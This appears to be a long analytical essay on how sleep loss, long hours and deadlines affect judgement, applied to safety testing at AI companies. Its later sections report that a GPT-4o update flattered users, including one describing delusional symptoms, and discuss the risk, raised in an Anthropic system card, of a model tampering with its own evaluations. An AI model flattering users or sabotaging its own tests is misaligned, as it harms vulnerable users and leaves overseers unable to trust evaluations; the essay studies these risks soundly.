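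After each week, participants played a game with two islands, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. On each turn there was a 10% chance that the islands would swap reward rates, so players had to keep watching for a change. After the week of short nights, they chose the better island as often as when they were rested.

The researchers did find a change in how people chose. They fitted a model in which players keep an estimate of each island's value and, after every visit, move it part of the way towards the result, 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing. When rested, people moved their estimate about 86% of the way after a reward, so an estimate of 0.5 rose to 0.93. After a week of short nights, they moved it more than 95% of the way, so a single win almost entirely replaced what they had learned before. They reacted to unrewarded visits about as strongly as when rested.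 Their choices also became slightly more random, though the evidence only just met the researchers' standard.

The pattern suggests that a tired team at an AI company might misjudge a release by giving a recent good result too much weight compared with months of mixed ones. This is an extrapolation from volunteers playing a game, and they did no worse at the game itself.

Other experiments suggest that tired people learn too little from negative feedback. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 adults after two nights of four hours in bed and after normal sleep. According to Jeryl Lim and colleagues, the short nights made participants less sensitive to negative feedback but not to rewards. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024) also found that sleep-deprived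 people made poorer use of negative feedback in risky decisions.

Jeryl Lim and colleagues mention several of their earlier experiments that bear more directly on risk. People had to combine what they already knew about the odds of an event with new evidence, and after sleep restriction they relied more on the original odds and less on the evidence. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help with a serious cyberattack. A test then gives a result that is six times as likely if the model can help as if it can't. The team should raise its estimate to 40%. If it gives the result half its proper weight (on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for evidence), its estimate will rise only to about 21%, and it may decide that the danger is still small enough to go ahead.

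Tired people overreacted to the latest reward in the island game but underreacted to new evidence in the odds experiments. Jeryl Lim and colleagues suggest that both the task and the number of short nights affect the result. Sleep loss also doesn't always make people reckless. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, young adults earned rewards by inflating a balloon on a screen, at the risk of bursting it. After a night awake they pumped 134 times on average, compared with 137 when rested. They responded in about half the time, but a few very slow responses at baseline may explain much of the difference.

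These games are very different from a release decision. A volunteer has one second to respond, without notes, colleagues or a chance to reconsider the next day. A company can write down beforehand which test result would stop a launch, so that even an exhausted team only has to read a number and follow the rule. The experiments are most worrying for decisions with no such rule, where someone has to notice that a result is strange.

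### Programmers and civil servants

*Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) studied a task closer to the work of an AI company. Forty-five computer science students in Italy had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a word game. Twenty-three had agreed to stay awake the night before, but the researchers excluded eight of them whose reaction tests suggested they had not followed the instructions properly. The remaining sleepless students' programs passed 14% of the software tests on average, compared with 29% for the students who had slept.

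The sleepless students also did less work on the program and followed the method they had learned less closely, but these differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The students chose which group to join, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had similar skills at the start of the course. Some students in the sleepless group had been awake for only 16 hours by the 9 a.m. start, so they must have slept the previous afternoon. The experiment supports the advice not to write code after a night without sleep, but it doesn't show what happens to experienced engineers who sleep six or seven hours a night for months.

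Fucci and colleagues also describe a study by Althoff and colleagues, which compared sleep records from wearable devices with the everyday typing and clicking of more than 31,000 Americans who used Microsoft's products. People who slept less than six hours reacted up to 4% more slowly the next day, and after two short nights in a row they could take six days to recover fully. The effect is small and concerns speed, but the slow recovery matters for anyone with one day off a week.

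Long hours may also affect thinking in ways largely unrelated to sleep. Marianna Virtanen and colleagues studied 2,214 middle-aged British civil servants from the long-running Whitehall II study, who took mental tests in 1997 to 1999 and again by 2004. CBS News' *Too Much Overtime Takes Mental Toll* reported that people who worked more than 55 hours a week scored lower on vocabulary and reasoning than those who worked 40 or fewer. *Overtime may kill brain cells* (Norton, 2009) adds that their reasoning also declined more over the period. The people working longer hours slept less, drank more and felt more stressed, but this didn't fully explain the results.

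HCPLive's *working long hours* reports differences of 0.6 to 1.4 points on the tests, which the researchers likened to the effect of smoking. These differences are small for an individual and hard to interpret. The people who worked long hours already had lower vocabulary scores at the first test, and vocabulary changes slowly, so some of the difference may predate the long hours. People whose reasoning was getting worse may also have needed more time to finish the same work. And most employees of AI startups are decades younger than these civil servants.

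There is little other research to settle the question. *The effects of work on cognitive functions*, a systematic review, includes only three studies of prolonged working hours, and all three linked longer hours to worse performance. There is much more evidence on physical health. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that working 55 hours or more a week caused about 745,000 deaths from stroke and heart disease in 2016.

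No experimenter has assigned engineers to 72-hour weeks for a year and tested their judgement. Trials that shortened hospital doctors' shifts come closest, but they mainly changed the length of shifts, not the kind of thinking the work required. For now, the fatigue case against 996 rests on laboratory studies of more severe sleep loss and on surveys that can't separate the effects of long hours from differences in the people who work them.

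### Sleep and honesty

Good judgement also depends on being willing to act on an inconvenient result. *Lack of sleep and unethical conduct* (Barnes, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2011) argues that sleep restores self-control, so tired people behave less ethically. In its laboratory studies, people who had slept less had less self-control and behaved less ethically. Supervisors surveyed in several kinds of workplace also reported more unethical behaviour from employees who slept little or badly.

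In *Lack of sleep may produce unethical behavior, management research shows* (2012), Barnes warned that managers who push people to work long hours, late nights or unpredictable schedules may be encouraging misconduct. He added that managers can't and shouldn't control all of their employees' sleep.

Barnes and colleagues based this work on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control is a limited resource that people use up. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce a standard ego-depletion experiment with more than 2,000 participants and found almost no effect. The link between sleep and misconduct might still exist for another reason, but it has lost the explanation that made it convincing. The workplace survey is also weak evidence by itself, since people with something to hide may sleep badly, and supervisors may think worse of employees who look exhausted.

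Even if the link is real, cheating in an experiment is a poor model for what might go wrong at an AI company. A tired evaluator is more likely to skip a dull check, intending to do it later, than to falsify a result. That wouldn't be dishonest, but it would leave the company just as badly informed.

### What researchers notice about themselves

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at Ai2, wrote in the Interconnects post *Burning out* that "working too hard forces you to take narrower and less creative approaches." He said that as he gets closer to burnout, he writes worse and is less able to spot technical dead ends.

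Lambert's account covers only one person, and the effects of tiredness can't be separated from those of the rest of the job. He had recently moved from ordinary research to coordinating a team, and said he had to keep more and more technical detail in his head. That alone could leave less room for new ideas. But recognising a dead end means giving up a plan when results show it isn't working, which Whitney's sleep-deprived volunteers struggled to do. A safety team needs the same skill when a test it trusts stops giving useful answers.

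But Lambert also quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that top researchers "said repeatedly that they work long hours by choice". He rowed for Cornell as a student, and he compares the commitment of the best AI teams to that of a crew that loves training so much that 20 hours a week on top of a full degree feels easy. He thinks some of OpenAI's core staff feel the same way about their work, though he also thinks the best researchers feel they have to work this much or fall behind.

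Choosing to work long hours may well protect people from some of the harm. Someone absorbed in the work will probably stay more alert than someone who is bored and resentful, and may also need less sleep than most people. But enthusiasm can't replace lost sleep, and it may encourage people to stay up later. Researchers who say they feel fine may be wrong, because after the first few nights Van Dongen's volunteers barely noticed their performance getting worse. A company could check whether its staff are affected by giving them the ten-minute attention test at the start of a sprint and again in the third week.

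## What does a deadline do to how people and groups weigh risk?

Time pressure and tiredness are separate problems, and long hours can even relieve time pressure. Suppose a safety evaluation takes 240 hours of work and four people have a week to do it. On a 40-hour schedule they have 160 hours and leave a third of the work undone. On a 996 schedule they have 288, enough to finish and spend a day arguing about the results. But if the company moves the launch up to midweek, the 996 team has only 144 hours, fewer than the 40-hour team had in a full week, and its members are probably more tired.

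### Hurried people

In the best-known experiment on hurry, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students at Princeton to another building to give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man whom two religious figures have passed by. The others had an unrelated topic. Before setting off, each student heard either that they were late, that the assistant was ready for them, or that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each came across a shabbily dressed man slumped by the path, who was working for the researchers.

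| What the students heard | Students | Stopped to help |
|---|---|---|
| Already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Expected now | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |

Students who were about to talk about the Good Samaritan stopped more often than the others, 53% against 29%, but the difference could be chance in such a small sample. The size of the effect of hurry is also uncertain. If three more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have been 40%, close to that of the middle group.

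Stanford SPARQ, a behavioural science centre, explains the result by saying that people with time to spare notice more and can pursue several goals in order of importance, while people in a hurry have to choose. Some of the students who walked past arrived looking anxious, so they had probably noticed the man and felt torn. They had promised to be somewhere, and an assistant was waiting for them. An engineer with a launch date has made similar promises to colleagues, and keeping them can feel like the responsible thing to do.

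Other research asks whether people in a hurry are more likely to lie. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had people roll a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and paid them according to the number they reported. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a higher average indicates that some people in a group lied, though not which ones. In the second of two experiments, people who had eight seconds to report averaged about 4.4, and people with no time limit averaged about 3.4. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's automatic response is to serve themselves, and that they need time to overcome it.

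Each of those experiments had only 72 participants. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen et al., 2020) reports two preregistered repeats of the second experiment, with 428 people and then 297. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either repeat. The results of the first repeat were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. That repeat tested people in large groups, unlike the original experiment, so the second repeat used small groups to check whether group size mattered.

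Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) had 1,297 participants play a game in which one player can profit by misleading another. Participants were more honest when they had to answer quickly than when they had to wait first. A deadline therefore probably doesn't tempt an evaluator to fake a result. The more likely danger is that the evaluator passes over something that needs attention, as the students did.

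### Disagreement close to a deadline

Groups usually decide whether a company takes a risk, so it matters how a group treats someone who objects. In 1991, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster studied groups of Israeli scouts who had to agree on where to hold a camp. One scout in each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued either for the site the others preferred or for one they didn't want. This scout spoke up either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. Afterwards, members gave their opinions of one another.

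The scouts thought less of the dissenter than of the scout who agreed, and they were harshest when the dissenter raised the same objection close to the deadline.

Groups might reject late dissenters just out of annoyance, since a last-minute objection wastes time that others have already spent. Kruglanski and Webster therefore ran two more experiments in which they instead varied the noise in the room, which makes thinking harder without making an objection late. Groups in noisy rooms also rejected dissenters more.

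Kruglanski's explanation is the need for closure, the wish to settle a question quickly and keep it settled. People with a strong need for closure seize on early information that suggests an answer, then freeze and stop taking in anything that might unsettle it. A deadline strengthens the need because leaving a question open becomes riskier as time runs out. Anything that makes thinking unpleasant, including noise, boredom and tiredness, has a similar effect, so a sprint could strengthen the need through both the deadline and tiredness. Some people also have a stronger need for closure than others whatever the circumstances, and Webster and Kruglanski published a questionnaire in 1994 to measure it.

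Kruglanski and Freund had shown this seizing directly in a 1983 experiment. People predicted how well a candidate would do in a job after reading favourable and unfavourable information in different orders. Those under time pressure relied more on whatever they had read first. The effect was weaker when people expected to justify their judgement to others.

A team at an AI company may face this problem in practice, because it sees a model's impressive results for months before the safety evaluation comes back. If the evaluation arrives the day before launch, the person who brings it is also in the position of the scout who spoke late. Judging by the 1983 result, asking the team to explain its decision to an outsider might help, but only if the outsider has time to listen.

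### First leanings

In 1999, Janice Kelly and Steven Karau tested how pressure affects groups that have to share information. Groups of three decided which of two drugs a company should market. In his dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau used this kind of task and gave members different fact sheets, which they could consult during the discussion. As with Schulz-Hardt's job candidates, the combined facts favoured one choice, but an individual's sheet might not.

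Suppose drug A has six advantages and drug B has four. Each group member's sheet lists all four of B's advantages but only two of A's, a different two on every sheet. Everyone arrives thinking B is better by four to two, though pooling their facts would show that A is better by six to four. If they begin by asking who prefers what, they find that they all agree and may never share those facts.

Kelly and Karau found that groups tended to choose the drug their members initially favoured, and that time pressure could strengthen this tendency. Time pressure could therefore improve or worsen a decision, depending on whether the initial preference was right.

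Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, points out that Kelly and Karau's rushed groups tended to solve problems in which the decisive facts were scattered among the members, although time pressure should have made this harder. Perhaps some rushed groups focus on the facts that matter, while groups with plenty of time drift towards discussing what everyone already knows.

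### When speed does no harm

Hurrying is fairly safe if a group's first leaning is usually right. Suppose a company always leans towards release, and 19 of its 20 models are safe. Pressure that strengthens this leaning will lead to the right decision 19 times, and a manager looking back on those launches would see that rushing did no harm. Rushing does harm only with the unsafe model, when someone needs to change the group's mind.

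Familiar tasks also suffer less from speed. In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns found that players' results in blitz chess, with less than 5% of the usual thinking time, accounted for up to 81% of the differences in their overall skill. Strong players apparently recognise good moves from positions they have seen before. Better players usually remain better in blitz, though they may not play as well as they would with hours to think. DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a software vendor's digest of a research review, reports that time pressure harms expert programmers less than novices and that experts sometimes do better under it. But experience helps less with new dangers, and safety evaluations of a frontier model are partly a search for them.

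Teresa Amabile of Harvard Business School and her colleagues collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 people working on projects at seven American companies. Their paper *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002) reported that people were 45% less likely to think creatively on days of very high time pressure than on other days, though they generally rated themselves as more creative on the pressured days. Van Dongen's sleep-restricted volunteers were similarly poor at noticing their own decline.

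Some people did have new ideas under heavy pressure, and they described feeling as if they were on a mission. They could work on one problem uninterrupted for much of the day, and they understood why it was urgent. But on most pressured days people felt they were on a treadmill, running between meetings and reacting to changes of plan.

Researchers at frontier labs who call their work the most interesting problem in the world probably have more mission days than most employees do. The diaries can't prove that focus caused the creativity, since people who are making progress may also feel less bothered by interruptions. Creative work on a task is also different from weighing its risks. A focused team tries to keep out interruptions, including questions about whether it should be doing the task at all.

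### Shortcuts that managers can't see

A deadline can also affect quality when people know what careful work would require. Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modelled programmers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A programmer who can't finish properly in time can either ask for an extension, which their manager notices at once, or take a shortcut, such as leaving out a check, which the manager may never notice.

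Managers usually respond by adding slack, such as allowing 13 days for a job that should take ten. Austin showed that this doesn't always protect quality, and a simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two programmers work on separate parts of a project, and each may find that their own deadline is impossible. A programmer who asks for an extension loses 10 points of reputation if the colleague finishes on time, but none if the colleague also asks, because the deadlines then look unreasonable. A programmer who takes a shortcut loses 3 points, since it may cause trouble later.

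If the colleague is reliably honest, the average loss from asking is 10 points multiplied by the chance that the colleague's deadline was achievable.

| Chance that a deadline is impossible | Average cost of asking | Cost of a shortcut | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 | Shortcut |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | Shortcut |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | Ask |

Adding slack might lower the chance of an impossible deadline from 50% to 10%. Shortcuts become rarer, but a programmer who gets an impossible deadline still takes one, and has more reason to, because asking for more time now makes them stand out. If the chance is 80%, missing a deadline is so common that nobody needs to hide it. StickyMinds's *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality* reports that Austin concluded developers need tighter deadlines, and INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001),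 a press release from the journal's publisher, has that conclusion in its headline.

Even at 80%, the programmers may still not be honest. If each expects the other to take a shortcut and so appear to finish on time, asking loses a programmer the full 10 points, and both cut corners. Derek Jones, who blogs about software research, describes Austin's model as a prisoner's dilemma. That model also has two stable outcomes, and which one a team reaches depends on what its members believe about each other.

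The argument for very tight deadlines also holds only if the manager forgives everyone when everyone is late. A company that has announced a launch date might instead blame all its evaluators. Studies of real programmers have mixed results too. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014), in *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development*, describe a widely accepted view that groups improve under pressure up to a point and then get worse, but add that researchers have no agreed theory of time pressure.

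Testing may be especially vulnerable to time pressure. In the review that DX summarised, reports of time pressure most often concerned quality assurance, possibly because programmers traditionally test software last, when earlier delays have already used up the time. The number of reports doesn't measure the size of the effect, but the same explanation applies to a safety evaluation that can't begin until the model is nearly finished.

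### Twice as many code changes

A recent case partly tests Austin's worry about hidden shortcuts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output in pull requests, or proposed code changes, which rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

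The share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier one, didn't rise, even though this target gave engineers an obvious reason to make more changes with less care. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The case that He and colleagues studied does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the AI tools also made each change faster to write. Output barely moved when the company announced the target, but rose when individual developers started using the tools. Their active days rose only from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in output.

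The shortage of time seems to have moved to code reviewers. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%.

These percentages understate the growth in code that gets no human review, because the number of changes also tripled. For every 100 changes at the start, about 11 had no human review. There were later 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them had none. People commented on about 65 of those 310 changes, up from 39 of the original 100. They also spent longer on AI-written changes than on others and commented on them slightly more. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved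 without comment roughly doubled.

Revert rates may not reveal the faults that tired or rushed reviewers miss, because a change is reverted only when someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best way to fix it. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 changes are faulty, and 10 of those visibly break something and are reverted. Output then doubles to 2,000 changes, of which 60 are faulty, but most of the extra faults cause no visible problem at first, such as a weakness that an attacker could use next year. If 20 visibly break something and are reverted, the revert rate is still 1%, although the share of faulty changes has risen from 2% to 3%.

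He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but they couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. They also checked whether developers were more likely to fix a bug than add a feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and found no clear difference. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out a slow decline.

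Faults in safety evaluations are even harder to detect this way. If an evaluator skips a test, nothing breaks and there is nothing to revert. The company may find out only if the model later does something harmful that the test would have caught.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers argued by telephone about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. They went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold.

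The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening before the launch hour by hour. NASA had called off that day's launch at 12:36 p.m. because of high winds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast of cold weather alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters.

| Time (Florida) | What happened | Hours until planned launch |
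|---|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Thiokol engineers meet about the cold | 19 |
| 5:45 p.m. | First call, in which Thiokol suggests waiting until at least noon | 16 |
| 8:45 p.m. | Second call, in which Thiokol advises against launching below 53°F | 13 |
| 10:30 p.m. | Thiokol leaves the call to confer | 11 |
| 11:00 p.m. | Thiokol returns and recommends launching | 10½ |

Thiokol recommended against launching Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the booster seals had flown. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that cold rubber would seal more slowly. NASA managers asked for numbers, and he had none beyond what he had presented. George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. His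 colleague Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and said the rule might delay the next launch until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes alone and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, repeated their case with a sketch and photographs, then stopped when they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

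Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening the company instead tried to prove that the rocket would fail, and couldn't. He didn't notice the switch until days later. This resembles what Kruglanski calls freezing, since the group treated the launch as settled and demanded proof only from the people who wanted to reopen the decision.

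Other evidence suggests that pressure to keep the schedule mattered. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, and the Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. But the managers had time to deliberate. The second call lasted about two and a half hours, and Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to speak could. They could also have moved the deadline, as they had done that day because of wind.

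More time might not have helped unless someone had looked at the data differently. The night before the Challenger launch, Marshall's managers pointed out that a seal had let gas past on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature wasn't the problem. Nobody that night compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage, though it would have taken only a few minutes by hand. The Commission later did so and found that all four launches at 65°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

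Tiredness may have affected the decision. Investigators asked the participants at Marshall and in Florida to reconstruct their previous five days, and the Commission reported that some key managers had slept very little the night before the call, or had been up since early morning, because of the cancelled launch. It said that this "may have contributed significantly" to the atmosphere of the call, but drew no firm conclusion about how work schedules affected managers' judgement. The investigators couldn't know what the same managers would have decided if they had been rested.

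The effect of fatigue was clearer three weeks earlier, before a different shuttle flight. Console operators misread an error message and accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. They were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row, and an internal report listed fatigue among the main causes. A preset temperature limit automatically stopped the countdown 31 seconds before launch, so nobody had to persuade a manager to stop it.

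Many of the ground crew also worked hours that would be extreme even at an AI startup. One team leader worked 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in successive weeks that January. A manager at his employer, the contractor Lockheed, told investigators that overtime was mostly voluntary and that people would speak up when they got tired. The Commission concluded that the ground crew's work did not cause the Challenger accident, but warned that people's willingness to work such hours, "while admirable", raised serious questions where critical decisions were at stake.

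The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation depends much less on the deadline. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that engineers and managers had gradually accepted more and more damage to the seals, because each shuttle came back safely and their analysis seemed to justify the next flight. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The Commission's evidence also fits her account, since Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of seal damage, six times in a row before Challenger. People who had grown used to the damage over years might have dismissed Boisjoly's warning even with a month to consider it.

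The dispute also never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. No one had invited a safety representative to the call, and the four most senior launch officials testified that they did not know Thiokol had objected. Mulloy had complained that night that it was too late to add a temperature limit to the launch rules. Gene Thomas, the launch director and one of the four officials, said he would not have launched if the rules had included the 53-degree limit.

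## Has lack of time weakened safety testing at AI companies?

Some companies have clearly cut the time for testing models before release, and in one case an outside tester gave no verdict because the work would have taken too long. It is much harder to find a case where a lack of testing time led a company to release a model it should have held back. In the best-documented case of testers working extreme hours, they were trying to meet a launch date.

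### Nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in Fortune, in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, that OpenAI chose the date to take attention away from Google. GPT-4o was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cyberattacks and persuasion. OpenAI had promised not to release a model it rated high or critical.

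The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had squeezed these safety checks into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people told the paper that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

Kahn and colleagues put the time at nine days. The two figures may describe the same period, since a working week and the weekends on either side make nine days. One of their sources said testers worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams begged Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches against the wishes of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. By the launch, the testers had not finished or verified all their work, although their preliminary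 view was that GPT-4o was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal had already published parts of this timeline, and several sources confirmed them to Fortune.

Few people can have worked 20 hours a day for nine days, because that leaves only four hours for sleep, food and travel. The source may have meant the worst days or the worst-affected people. But someone who slept even four hours a night for nine nights would have lost more sleep than Van Dongen's volunteers did in two weeks of six-hour nights, so the laboratory findings may well apply to these testers.

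OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful, and she promised more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but said the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also warned the internal group that advises OpenAI's leaders on risk to expect little time to review the results.

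Some of the testing took place outside that week. OpenAI also used more than 100 external "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix it. OpenAI's published safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card*, says they covered subjects from misinformation to violence. They worked from early March to late June, testing unfinished versions of the model for about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for about six weeks after it.

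The strongest evidence that OpenAI deliberated is a fallback plan. In April, the testing team agreed with Murati and other leaders that if testing revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could then respond to a bad result without delaying the launch. But the plan could only help with problems that the testers found before 13 May.

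According to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, which would have made it a high-risk model. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the right rating was medium. Its system card rates persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three areas low. If OpenAI is right, hurrying did no harm. Even so, the company had to settle the question after releasing the model, when withdrawing it would have hurt the company far more than launching the older version.

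### o1, four months later

OpenAI's next important model, o1, came out in September 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to release it almost as soon as the company had trained it, a source told Kahn and colleagues, largely to impress investors in a funding round. Many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready, but the company overruled them. The team that makes models safer and more helpful after their main training was still working on o1 after the launch.

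OpenAI answered with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations. Neither side mentioned working hours. The objectors seem to have spoken up in time and lost the argument, so more rest would not have changed the outcome.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for testing its models from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to a summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless", and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares it with the six months OpenAI had allowed for GPT-4. When asked about the report,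 an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing took place. One person testing half-time for six months puts in about 520 hours, while 15 people testing full-time for one week put in 600. Companies also had more automated tests in 2025 than in 2022, so each hour may have achieved more. But adding testers to a single week doesn't give them time to puzzle over unexpected results. A tester who sees a strange result on Thursday may need to design a new experiment to explain it, and 14 colleagues can't do much to speed that up.

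Staff losses may be another cause. Nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in the six months to October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, while the company grew from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800 in less than a year. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes a substantial reduction in the safety workforce in the year before April 2025. If a team loses half its members, a job that used to take one week takes two, unless the remaining members work 80-hour weeks. Staff losses could therefore lead to both long hours and incomplete tests even if the company doesn't bring any launch date forward.

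Later that month, OpenAI made a bad release decision that nobody has blamed on tiredness. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. When one wrote about giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. The company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had felt before launch that something was off, but the company went ahead because the measurements and the reactions of trial users looked good. As with the temperature warning before the Challenger launch, the decision-makers knew of the objection but gave it too little weight.

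### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In a section of the system card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic explains that staff used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad intentions could tamper with the tests meant to catch it.

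Anthropic judged the risk to be small because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since Opus 4.6 had helped repair some of the tests used to look for those goals. But tampering with them would have required capable, consistent deception that nobody noticed, and nothing suggests that this happened.

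Anthropic was mainly worried about the future. It warned that if development schedules stay compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Something similar happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human reviewers didn't keep up with the extra code. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and working on safeguards.

Time pressure also mattered because test results were no longer clear. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. The company had planned to rule this out with scores on set tasks, but Opus 4.6 scored roughly at the level where those tasks could no longer do so. Anthropic instead relied on impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher with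 the tools available then or soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

A survey of colleagues gives a company less protection from tired or hurried judgement than a fixed score that stops a release. Anthropic's procedure still gives some protection, because specialist teams write a report, a separate team criticises it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. The card doesn't list how many days each step took.

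Anthropic had also promised a report on the risk that its most capable models might sabotage its work. It prepared the report on Opus 4.6 before the launch but published it afterwards, by 10 February. That order is reasonable if the decision-makers had read the report by then, but outsiders could not object before the launch.

None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic worked long hours on Opus 4.6. The statement describes too little time and heavy reliance on AI, which could happen on a 40-hour week. Publishing it also counts somewhat in the company's favour, since a team with no time to reflect would probably not have raised the problem.

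### How outside testers inherit deadlines

AI companies also ask outsiders to test their models, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can work on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute. These testers can't start until a company sends them a nearly finished model, and their results can't affect the release if they arrive after it. A company might plan to give testers the model four weeks before launch. If training then runs two weeks late and fixing faults takes another week, the testers have one week left unless the company postpones the launch.

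miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. The author compiled the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it, so it is a starting point and may contain errors.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
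| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

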